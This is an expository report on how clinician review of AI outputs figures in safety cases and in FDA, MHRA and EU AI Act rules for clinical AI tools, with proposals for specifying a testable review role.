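# Clinician judgment and human review in the safety case for clinical AI tools

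## What is the clinician expected to do when an AI tool advises on a patient?

Clinical AI tools are software that turns information about a patient, such as a scan, a recorded conversation or blood results, into output a clinician can use in that patient's care. The manufacturer usually expects a clinician to review the output, correct any errors and decide what to do next, and much of the case for the tool's safety depends on that expectation. The clinician's tasks vary widely between kinds of tool.

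### Drafts, recommendations, alerts, image readers and triage

Some AI tools write a draft for the clinician to check. An ambient scribe, for example, is software that listens to a consultation and writes it up. In the examples in *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026), from the UK medicines and medical devices regulator (MHRA), the clinician reviews and corrects the summary before it goes into the patient's electronic record. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells health organisations to make sure that users review and approve any output before anything further happens with it. With a scribe, the clinician was in the room, so she can check the draft against her own memory. Memory is less help with another MHRA example, a discharge letter that the software drafts partly from the patient's record, because the doctor who signs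 it may not have witnessed some of what it describes.

The clinician has more to do when a tool makes a recommendation. One example in the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is software that suggests a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another is software that drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, which a health professional should then review, revise and finalise. The FDA describes such software as meant to inform or influence a decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgment. The clinician can't check these outputs against memory, so she has to work out whether the reasoning holds for the patient in question.

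Clinicians receive alerts without asking for them. Software can calculate a running risk of sepsis or cardiac arrest from the health record, and a hospital can set it to page a nurse when the score crosses a threshold. The nurse then goes to the bedside and decides whether the patient is really deteriorating. When a score stays below the threshold, the software sends no alert, and nobody specifically reviews that result. If the tool misses a case, the only protection is the monitoring staff were already doing.

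With medical images the order of events matters. When the software works as a second reader, the radiologist first reads the scan unaided and forms a view, and only then switches on the marks that the software has placed on suspicious areas. With a concurrent reader the marks are on the screen from the start. The software may be identical in both cases, yet in the first the radiologist has an independent opinion to compare with the marks and in the second she may not. (In screening programmes where two people read every mammogram, "second reader" can also mean that software takes the place of one of them.)

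Triage software sets the order in which patients are seen. A tool that detects possible bleeding on a head scan can move that scan to the top of the radiologist's list. DeepX AI, a triage tool for skin lesions, is one of seven products in the second phase of the MHRA's regulatory sandbox, a programme in which the regulator and developers try out how the rules work on real products. A clinician may still look at every case, but a triage error can delay that review. If the software misses a bleed, the scan waits behind less urgent ones, and the radiologist may catch the mistake too late to help the patient.

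### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on AI oversight usually classify these arrangements by where the human stands relative to a "loop" of decision and action. *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, a graphic from the American Medical Informatics Association, describes three positions. With a human in the loop, a person reviews the output before any action follows. With a human on the loop, the AI acts independently while a person supervises and steps in if needed. With the human out of the loop, the AI decides and acts without human review.

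Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, tie the first two positions to risk, using examples from clinical trials. When software screens candidates for a trial, a researcher is in the loop and confirms each selection, because a wrong choice could hurt someone. The human is on the loop when software processes reports of non-serious side effects, since it can handle most of them alone and pass on only those it can't settle, such as a report that may be serious after all. The paper adds another category, human in command, for ultimate authority over the system and its aims.

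The labels are useful, but they don't fit whole products well. A sepsis alert puts a nurse in the loop for each patient it flags, but it prompts no one to check the patients it doesn't flag. A triage tool reorders a list before anyone has looked at it, so the human check comes afterwards, even if a radiologist eventually reads every scan. More importantly, "in the loop" describes a person's place in the process, not how carefully they review the output. It applies equally to a radiologist who studies each mark for a minute and one who clicks through them at the end of a night shift. AMIA's own graphic carries a caution that a human "check" is not enough.

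### Reviewing the output and deciding about the patient

The clinician has two jobs, which accounts of the role tend to treat as one. The first is to check the AI output. This check is intended human review when the tool's intended use assumes that a clinician will make it before the output affects care. The second is professional judgment, the clinician's own decision about the patient, which she would owe the patient even without the software.

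Health Education England's *Aspects of clinical reasoning and decision making (CRDM)*, which draws on interviews with clinicians, describes what goes into that decision. This includes the patient's history, test results, imaging, colleagues' opinions, the patient's preferences, professional experience and some intuition. These often contradict each other, and the clinician has to judge how much weight each one deserves and when to disregard one altogether. The interviewees thought an AI output should enter this process as an estimate with some uncertainty, much like an outside opinion.

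The antibiotic tool shows how the two jobs come apart. Take three patients, all invented.

1. The tool recommends a drug that failed in this patient last month. The failure is in the record that the tool processed. The doctor notices and changes the prescription.
2. The tool recommends the drug that the guidelines support, given everything in the record. The patient explains that it made her so ill years ago that she stopped after two days, and that she won't take it again. The doctor prescribes something else.
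3. The tool recommends the right drug. The doctor has no new information but doesn't like the look of it, and prescribes a worse one.

In the first case, the doctor rightly overrode a faulty recommendation. In the second, the output was an accurate reading of the record, but the doctor was still right to depart from it. In the third, the doctor replaced a good recommendation with a bad prescription. The software's log records all three cases the same way, as overrides. A hospital that counts overrides as errors caught will wrongly credit the third doctor, and one that counts them as failures to follow good advice will wrongly blame the second.

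Some recommendations are hard to classify as right or wrong. If a patient has an allergy that nobody recorded, a recommendation can be wrong for her but right on the information available. It is probably most workable to judge the output against what the tool is supposed to deliver from the inputs it gets, and to treat missing inputs as a separate hazard that needs its own protection. But somebody has to define an error before counting errors, because different definitions will give different counts for the same clinic.

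Separating review from professional judgment also helps answer the argument that the human check will soon do more harm than good. Rattan (2025) discusses this in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?*, writing as an adviser to Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors and dentists in legal disputes. He points out that clinicians make mistakes, especially when they are tired or overworked, and that some software already detects tooth decay on X-rays about as well as dentists do, sometimes better. If the software keeps improving, the dentist who signs off its findings could become the part of the system that introduces errors. Rattan does not think this has happened yet. He also says that talking through uncertainty with patients and obtaining their consent can't be delegated to an algorithm. The risk that dentists will introduce errors is a strong objection to relying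 on review for ever. It is a much weaker objection to professional judgment, since even a perfect reading of an X-ray doesn't settle whether the patient wants the tooth treated.

Health Education England notes that an AI prediction that goes against a clinician's intuition may be correct, because the software can pick up patterns that people miss. Review therefore doesn't mean simply trusting one's instincts over the tool. Health Education England also notes that clinicians have long worked with unreliable information, such as the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, but that a laboratory test tends to err at much the same rate across broad groups of patients. An AI tool's accuracy, by contrast, can fall sharply at the edge of what it was built for, often for unknown reasons. So the reviewer has the awkward task of staying sceptical of individual outputs from a tool she has good reason to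 trust in general.

The most familiar way for a clinician to fail at this is automation bias, which means following automated advice despite evidence against it, or missing something because the system did not flag it. According to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a legal commentary, the FDA raises the problem in its 2026 guidance, particularly for decisions under time pressure. Fatigue and time pressure are both common in hospital work, and the MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) lists both as reasons why clinicians come to rely on a tool too much.

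### How review enters a safety argument

A manufacturer starts by stating the device's intended use ("intended purpose" in UK and EU law): what the device is for, who uses it, on whom and in what setting. The MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023) divides this statement into four elements: the structure and function of the device, the patients, the users and the environment. The MHRA considers a statement vague if it leaves out how the output should influence clinical decisions. Under its model statement for an imaginary eye-screening product, trained optometrists can use the software to help identify early diabetic eye disease in adults between 40 and 70 with confirmed type 2 diabetes, on named scanners, with a sensitivity of at least 97% (the share of diseased eyes it detects) and a specificity of at least 88% (the share of healthy eyes it clears).

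The statement is much more precise than most people's first attempt would be, but both percentages describe the software. The statement presents the optometrist as a trained user who gets help, and it does not specify how often she should spot the diseased eyes that the software passes as healthy.

A reader would look for the clinician's expected role in the safety case. *Safety cases for digital health innovations* (Sujan and Habli, 2021) explains that a safety case communicates why a system is acceptably safe for use in a particular environment, through an explicit argument and a body of evidence. It compares the safety case to the discussion section of a research paper, where scientists explain what their results do and do not establish. The practice comes from heavy industry, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces it to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957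 and the loss of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Safety cases are useful here because they require someone to write the reasoning down, but Sujan and Habli found no conclusive evidence that they improve outcomes. They also cite the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006, which criticised a tick-box approach to safety cases.

That reasoning starts with claims and links them to evidence through an argument. ISO's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2025), an international specification for the health sector, defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that some clearly defined property stays within stated limits, with a stated degree of uncertainty, under stated conditions and for a stated period. An argument connects smaller claims to a larger one, such as "the scribe is acceptably safe in this clinic", and evidence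 is what someone can measure to show that a claim holds.

Many of the smaller claims concern risk controls, which are measures that lower the probability or severity of a harm and whose effect somebody has to verify. The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* puts both the controls and continuing checks on whether they work at the core of a safety case. Smart infusion pumps, for example, deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate and carry a drug library, but staff can override them. Sujan and Habli suggest that a hospital regularly audit the pump's event log to see whether staff override the pump more often than the hospital assumed in its safety case.

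Human review of an AI output is a risk control because it is supposed to stop wrong outputs from reaching patients, but it may be a weak one. The MHRA ranks warnings as the lowest level of risk reduction, below safer design and other protective measures, and an instruction in the manual for the clinician to check every output looks like a warning.

### An assumption or a controlled variable

A manufacturer can include clinician review in a safety case in two ways. The first is as an assumption, which ISO defines as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Some assumptions are necessary, because a manufacturer can't prove everything about a hospital it has never visited. But if review is an assumption, nobody has to produce evidence for it, and the rest of the argument proceeds as if the clinician's attention never varied.

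The second way is to treat review as a controlled variable, meaning a condition that affects safety and that people therefore specify, keep within limits, measure and correct. In engineering, a controlled variable is a quantity that a system measures and keeps near a target. In a newborn baby's incubator, for example, a sensor reads the air temperature, a controller compares the reading with the setting, and the heater makes up the difference. The temperature is measured throughout the incubator's use because a reading from the day the hospital bought it wouldn't show whether it is warm today. A control variable in an experiment is different, because the researcher holds it constant so that it can't confuse the result. A chemist studying how concentration affects a reaction, for instance, keeps all the flasks at one temperature.

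"Controlled variable" is used here in its engineering sense, as a description rather than an established term in clinical AI. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) comes close to it by calling human oversight a "lifecycle variable" that may be inadequate as a fixed safety control. The comparison with an incubator is imperfect because an incubator's sensor gives a reading at any moment, whereas a hospital may learn that an AI output was wrong only weeks later, or never, and so may not know whether the reviewer should have caught it.

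If a manufacturer writes only "a clinician reviews the output" in a safety case, the sentence falls short of ISO's definition of a claim. It names an activity but sets no limit, such as the share of wrong outputs that the clinician has to correct. It also gives no conditions, though a review with ten minutes and the patient in the room differs from one with forty seconds and a full waiting room. Finally, it gives no period over which anyone can count on the review.

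## Where do device rules assume that a clinician will review the output?

Regulators also assume that a clinician will review the output, starting when they decide which products to regulate. In the United States and Great Britain, this assumption helps determine whether software counts as a medical device, and so whether the manufacturer has to meet device rules before selling it. In the European Union, the law makes human oversight one of the duties that come with high-risk AI. In all three places, the rules are far more specific about whether a clinician can review an output than about how often clinicians find the errors in it.

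### The four criteria in US law

Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The exclusion, in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, covers a software function only if the function meets all four of the following criteria, shortened here from the FDA's guidance.

1. The manufacturer does not intend the function to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements.
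2. The manufacturer intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as studies and guidelines.
3. The manufacturer intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. The manufacturer intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats an individual patient.

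Software that analyses medical images is a device, however carefully a clinician reviews its output. One of the FDA's examples is a program that uses scans to draw up a radiotherapy plan, which a health professional then reviews. Another is software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. Heart tracings and continuous glucose readings count as patterns, so software that interprets them is also a device, but a single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as ordinary medical information.

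Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is a device, even where the same advice to a doctor might fall outside the rules. The expectation that a clinician will review the output therefore makes the most legal difference for software that uses text and single results from the record to make recommendations to a doctor or nurse.

### What counts as independent review

Such software can still fail the independent-review criterion. The manufacturer must let the professional examine the basis for a recommendation, and must not intend her to rely primarily on the recommendation. Both requirements concern the manufacturer's design and intentions, so on its face the criterion would still be met if every doctor in a clinic accepted every recommendation without reading it.

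The FDA recommends that manufacturers explain, in the software or its labelling, who should use the tool and for which patients, what information it needs, and how they developed and tested it. This should let a clinician tell whether the patients in the development data resemble her own. Each output should also come with the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs. The FDA warns against information overload and wants the details that matter most for the decision to come first. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, identifies this emphasis on usability as a change from the previous version of the guidance.

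Two of the FDA's examples show how it decides which tools count as devices. Both tools rank approved treatments for a patient by analysing results in a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and one for depression. The cancer tool is not a device because it identifies the full study reports, explains the ranking, and points out which studies best match the patient. The depression tool is a device because it doesn't make the full reports available or identify the best-matching studies. The FDA classifies the tools by the information they give a doctor to review, even though a doctor in a hurry could prescribe the top treatment on either list without reviewing anything.

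A tool that doesn't adequately explain its recommendations can count as a device even if it was trained on a large dataset. The FDA describes a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The tool is a device because the doctor can't see clearly enough which information it uses, whether the developer tested it on independent data, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

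In each of these examples, the FDA assumes that the decision is not urgent and says that the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the evidence. The manufacturer doesn't have to find out whether the clinician has that time.

The criterion therefore requires that review be possible, but the FDA asks for no evidence that it works. According to the guidance, developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to evaluate whether their design meets the criterion. A usability test could show that doctors find the explanation and understand it. To test whether review catches errors, a developer could also include some wrong recommendations without telling the doctors and count how many they reject.

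### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026 and issued a further version on 29 January. The most visible change concerns software that gives one recommendation instead of several. The FDA still interprets the law to mean that software providing a specific output or directive doesn't qualify for the exemption. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it doesn't plan to enforce device requirements.

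KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), an opinion piece, claims that developers responded to the older guidance by offering several choices even when only one was appropriate. If so, the rule gave clinicians more to read without giving them a better check. But a doctor given a single recommendation can agree without considering anything else, whereas a list requires a choice. Much then depends on whether only one option really is appropriate, and the National Law Review observed that the FDA does not explain in the 6 January version how it will judge this.

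The FDA pairs its examples of acceptable single recommendations with close variants that it would still regulate.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA regulates as a device | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Does the same, but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Analysis of a signal |
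| Drafts a summary of the radiologist's own findings, with a diagnostic recommendation | Analyses the image to produce the findings | Analysis of an image |
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours | Urgency |
| Directs a patient with chronic low back pain to conservative care or a spine surgeon | Makes care recommendations for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
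| Estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | Urgency |

The FDA also changed its reasoning about urgent decisions. Under the 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the criterion on recommendations. The National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of that language and now considers urgency and the level of automation under the independent-review criterion. *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, from the consultancy Hardian Health, describes the changes as subtle, and they may not exempt much software in practice. According to the 29 January text, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the independent-review criterion because the professional is unlikely to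 have enough time to review the basis for the recommendation. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is still a device.

The FDA now explains more clearly that urgency matters because a clinician with no time can't be counted on to review the output. But it considers only the type of decision, not the conditions in which clinicians work. A doctor may have to decide on long-term arthritis treatment in the last minute of an overrunning appointment, even though the decision itself isn't urgent.

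At the same time, the FDA moved its discussion of automation bias to the independent-review criterion, according to another law firm's commentary, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The agency now treats automation bias as something that can make review ineffective, and uses this understanding to decide which products are devices. Developers of non-device software don't have to measure how much automation bias their own product causes.

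### Clinician supervision in the FDA's discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA issued *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper open for comment until 19 October 2026. Generative AI produces new text or other content in response to open-ended requests. The FDA stresses that the paper is not draft or final guidance and leaves open whether existing law would permit the approaches in it.

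The paper proposes to judge the risk of a software function on two axes. One is the consequence of relying on an incorrect output, from limited to severe. The other is what the function does, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions along it:

- information that doesn't direct anyone to act, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event
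- information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
- action under the supervision of a health professional
- fully autonomous action

A supervised function ranks below full autonomy but above any kind of advice. This seems right, because advice has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas a supervised system may already be acting when the clinician needs to step in. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the supervision as continuous, which would be difficult for a doctor with other patients.

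A tool's risk depends partly on the consequences of its use. Crowell & Moring contrast software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat with software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The stroke software carries more risk even if clinicians supervise both equally. Software that provides information can also be high-risk. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's account, gives the example of advice on how to adjust a patient's basal insulin.

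The discussion paper goes further than the January guidance by considering how well different users can check an output. Patients may be less able than professionals to notice a mistake, so the same function could rank as riskier when patients use it. The FDA is also considering a higher risk ranking for measurements and laboratory diagnostics, because even professionals often can't verify them independently. It also asks about tools for generalists as opposed to specialists. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA likens this approach to the independent-review criterion, since both depend on whether the user knows enough to evaluate the output.

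The FDA is sceptical of relying on a disclaimer alone for clinician review. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that adding the words "talk to your doctor" may not make an output any less directive. The disclaimer assumes that a clinician will review the advice, but the patient may never make an appointment.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes with ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which considers the probability and severity of harm. On this reading, an incorrect output is more likely to cause harm as oversight decreases. The comparison is helpful, but the position "under supervision", like the label "in the loop", covers both careful and careless reviewers, and the probability of harm would be very different between them.

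The evidence that the FDA is considering might fill that gap for some products. Manufacturers would first test the finished device on standard tasks, then confirm its performance under real or realistic conditions. Innolitics lists automation bias among the topics for testing, along with whether systems that carry out several steps on their own stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible. For the second step, a manufacturer could use shadow deployment, in which the software runs in a live clinic but its outputs don't affect care. This can show how often the software is wrong, but not how often a treating clinician would have corrected the error. A prospective study with clinicians using the tool could show both, but the FDA suggests that not every device would need one.

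The FDA has therefore not decided whether manufacturers would have to prove that supervision works. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't specify how much scrutiny devices in each part of the grid would receive, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes, which run from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk). The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which might include independent clinicians reviewing samples of real outputs. Those clinicians would be checking the software, and could assess the original reviewer only if they also knew what that reviewer did with each output.

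Companies can get supervised products to market under existing rules. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a narrow, clinician-supervised function that uses a large language model. Patients have a conversation with it, but it follows a fixed protocol. This design limits what can go wrong, so the FDA did not have to rely on supervision alone.

### Oversight duties in the EU's AI Act

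The AI Act addresses review in two articles on human oversight. Article 14 concerns the design of high-risk systems. Agent Liability EU's compliance guide, *EU AI Act Article 14 human oversight deployer requirements*, explains that developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them while they are running, not only afterwards.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out duties for deployers, which in health care means the hospital, practice or health service that puts the tool into use. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. They must also take technical and organisational measures to make sure that they use the system according to its instructions. This second duty could be important for clinical review, because if the manufacturer's instructions require a clinician to check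 every output, the hospital has to organise the work so that the check happens.

The EU approach goes beyond making review possible, because Article 26 covers some of the conditions a reviewer needs. A junior doctor who doesn't dare overrule the software, for example, lacks the authority the article requires. The support it requires could reasonably include enough time, although the article doesn't specify how much. But a hospital could appoint a well-trained radiologist with full authority and still not know how many of the software's errors she catches, because neither article sets a catch rate or requires the hospital to measure one.

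Neither article applies to medical devices yet. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the product-safety laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I.

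Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III, which include both oversight articles, have been postponed to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence*, from the association of the bodies that certify medical devices in the EU, confirms that lawmakers kept the laws on medical devices and laboratory diagnostics in Section A of Annex I. The amended Article 26, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, keeps the same wording on competence, training, authority and support.

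MedTech Europe (2026), the manufacturers' trade association, wanted more than a delay. It wanted lawmakers to bring the AI requirements into device law so that companies would not face two sets of obligations, and it complained that industrial AI got an exemption and medical devices did not. Manufacturers may still get a change, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for these products (Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026). A hospital that plans its oversight around Article 26 should therefore allow for a possible change in the legal route before August 2028.

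### Ambient voice tools in Great Britain

The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026, explains when software that listens to consultations is a medical device. The regulator's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, said that NHS organisations, suppliers and clinicians had asked for clarity (HTN, *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies*, 2026).

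The MHRA gives five examples of products that fall outside device regulation, and each produces something for a clinician to review: a transcript, a summary, structured data for the record, suggested clinical codes, or a draft letter. The product must also stay within what the clinician and patient discussed or what the record already contains. For example, the coding tool may match a code to a condition named in the conversation but may not deduce a diagnosis that nobody mentioned.

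Four further examples are devices, and they show how little it can take to cross the line.

- One scribe offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses or treatments. A warning that these don't replace traditional methods of diagnosis doesn't help the manufacturer.
- Another works exactly like the exempt summary tool, but the manufacturer advertises that it guides diagnosis and improves patient outcomes.
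- An AI agent saves its transcript to the record without a clinician's review, then decides which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them.
- A reporting tool suggests diagnoses for a clinician to review, but gives little or none of the reasoning behind them.

The reporting tool counts as a device even though a clinician reviews its suggestions, because she can't review the reasoning behind them and has to rely on the output. The MHRA's position here is close to the American idea of independent review, though the MHRA reaches it by asking whether the product has a medical purpose.

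The AI agent example is harder to interpret because, unlike an ordinary scribe, the agent both skips the clinician's review and makes medical decisions. The MHRA gives no example of a scribe that saves unreviewed summaries but orders nothing. A manufacturer that removed the review step from an exempt scribe could argue that the product still only documents the consultation, and the examples don't show whether the MHRA would agree.

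If a product is a device, the manufacturer has to work out its class. Software of this kind is in Class I by default, but a product that allows direct diagnosis belongs at least in Class IIa, where an independent approved body has to certify it. The MHRA considers a product to allow direct diagnosis if it provides "decisive information" for a diagnosis, or if the manufacturer claims that it supports a clinician in diagnostic tasks. This leaves little room to argue that a product belongs in Class I because the clinician makes the diagnosis. Software that estimates the probability of a disease, for use in choosing treatment, may therefore be in Class IIa even if a clinician reviews the estimate first.

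The MHRA doesn't ask for evidence that review works in any of the five exempt examples. It refers health organisations to NHS England's guidance for the safe use of products that are not devices. In England, then, the organisation that uses an exempt scribe is responsible for making sure that staff review its drafts. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology* adds that the MHRA's guidance doesn't cover Northern Ireland, where EU device law applies.

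### Does clinician review justify lighter regulation?

The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected to the MHRA's approach. It fears that regulators could treat similar technologies differently because of how manufacturers market them rather than how they work in clinical practice. The RCP argues that if a summary informs diagnosis, treatment or coding, the software provides "decision support in all but name".

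The MHRA's own examples support part of this criticism. The exempt summary tool and the one with the ambitious advertising have identical functions and presumably pose the same risks to patients. A manufacturer can take a tool out of device regulation by making more modest claims on its website. Manufacturers have a similar incentive to add "for clinician review" to a product description, which takes little effort and may put the product in a lower class or outside device regulation altogether. KevinMD's complaint about padded lists suggests that developers do shape products around such rules, although an opinion piece is weak evidence of how often this happens.

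The MHRA doesn't accept a general disclaimer if the manufacturer makes medical claims elsewhere, and it wants manufacturers to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the design. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the FDA's discussion paper as a sign that the agency will look at substance and context more than labels. The radiotherapy planner and the British reporting tool show that a manufacturer can't escape device rules simply by promising that a clinician will review the output.

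A good reply to the criticism is that review can change how a product works. If an AI scribe holds its draft note until a doctor approves it, she can delete a drug that the patient never mentioned. If the software files the note itself, a nurse may act on the error before a doctor has checked it. A regulator can test whether the software waits for approval, and it would be strange to ignore that step when regulating the two products.

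An approval step reduces risk only if the reviewer finds errors. Suppose that two hospitals use the same exempt scribe. In one, doctors read each draft right after the consultation. In the other, they approve thirty drafts together at the end of the day, mostly unread. The product has the same legal status in both hospitals, but in the second it works much like a scribe that files notes without approval.

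It is reasonable to treat clinician review as a feature of the product, but not to assume how much protection it gives. Relying on that review is safer for a short consultation summary, which the doctor can check from memory, than for a discharge letter drawn from a long record. Yet both products are on the MHRA's exempt list, and the manufacturer doesn't have to submit evidence about the reviewer for either.

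Regulators could still let manufacturers rely on clinician review to stay out of a higher device class, but ask them to test that review before launch. A manufacturer could give typical users a set of drafts with known errors and report how many errors they correct. The test would add some cost, and a good result wouldn't guarantee careful review on a busy ward, but it would at least help regulators judge whether review catches enough errors to justify the lighter treatment.

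## How can the clinician's role be written down so that it can be tested?

The statement that a clinician reviews the output gives a tester little to check. Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024), in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, trace the problem to companies that develop the algorithm in isolation and add a clinician at the end as a safety measure. The clinician then either rechecks everything, which uses up much of the time the tool should save, or gives up some control and trusts the output. If nobody specifies which she should do, she decides for herself, and probably decides differently on a quiet morning than at the end of a long shift.

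A specification that sets the clinician's role in advance needs eight fields: who the reviewer is and what her competence is, when she reviews the output, what else she sees, how much time she has, which kinds of error she should detect, what she may do about them, what is recorded, and under what conditions nobody should rely on her review.

### Four steps that can each fail

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a structure for these fields. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. It models oversight as a control loop, like the one in an incubator, with four steps: monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. In the paper's example of a head scan, the radiologist notices that the software has missed a bleed or marked one that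 isn't there. She assesses the danger to the patient, decides to override the output and changes the report.

Review can fail at any of these steps, and the remedies differ. The radiologist may not notice the missed bleed, or may notice it and think it trivial. She may see the danger but hesitate to contradict software that her head of department championed. Or she may decide to correct the report and find that it has already gone out. Training could help with the first two failures but would do nothing about the last.

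Gaube and colleagues also set out what each part of the loop requires. To monitor well, the reviewer must have the relevant information, detect it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible way to do so.

Their paper includes a template, which teams of co-authors filled in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and head scans. Filling it in for hiring exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the job to the other. The head-scan version would still be hard to test. It lists time pressure, interruptions and high workload as constraints but doesn't state how many minutes the radiologist has, and it doesn't separate the errors she could realistically catch from the ones she couldn't.

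### What goes in each field

The written role has to describe the reviewer's competence more specifically than a job title does. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote discharge notes using AI drafts. One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians deleted this, but the least experienced one left it in. One error is weak evidence, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, also reports suggestions that non-specialists and doctors in training may benefit from AI while accepting its output less critically. The clinicians who benefit most from a tool may therefore be the least likely to catch its errors.

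A specification should define when the clinician reviews the tool's output. It can require her to form her own view before she sees the output, as a radiologist does when the software is a second reader. It should also identify the last moment when a correction can still help the patient, which is the deadline for review.

The information a clinician sees limits the errors she can find. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, describes an AI summary that said a patient's diabetes medication was escalated because of worsening control. That reason sounds ordinary, but a clinician went back to the full record and found that the dose was raised because the patient had tolerated the lower one. The repeat blood test had not yet been done.

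Software can make this kind of check quicker. Yuan, Rui and colleagues (2025), in *LCDS*, describe a system that links the text of a discharge summary to its sources in the record. The links help a reviewer check what is in the draft, but not find what the software left out, because an omission has no sentence to link. The tool's own explanation is a weaker aid. Bao, Wu and colleagues point out in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) that a language model's explanation may omit the findings behind its decision. Their system instead logs a probability for every option at each step, so a reviewer can remove a test result, rerun the case and see whether the decision changes.

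The clinician also has information that the tool lacks. Habli and colleagues mention the "end of the bed" test, in which a doctor judges how ill a patient is by looking at her. If a hospital moves review to an office down the corridor, the clinician can't do this test.

The safety case should state the time allowed for the clinician's check in minutes, because "sufficient time" doesn't commit anyone to a specific amount. The hospital may then find that the tool saves less time than it expected. If it expected to save ten minutes per patient but didn't count a proper check that takes nine, the tool saves only one minute.

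Researchers have sorted the errors in AI-written documents into types. Under the protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the treating physician records errors in seven categories, including factual errors, omissions, contradictions and hallucinations (content that the source documents don't support). In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians sorted errors into four types and rated each error's potential for harm from 0 to 5. Whoever writes a review specification also has to consider what the reviewer needs to find each type. She can spot a contradiction by reading the draft carefully, but to find a hallucination she needs the record, and to find an omission she has to know what should be there.

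IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of device regulators, mentions overriding or reversing recommendations and interrupting the automation as actions for the reviewer. The list of actions should include discarding the output and doing the task by hand, because a doctor who can only edit may polish a draft that she should have rejected.

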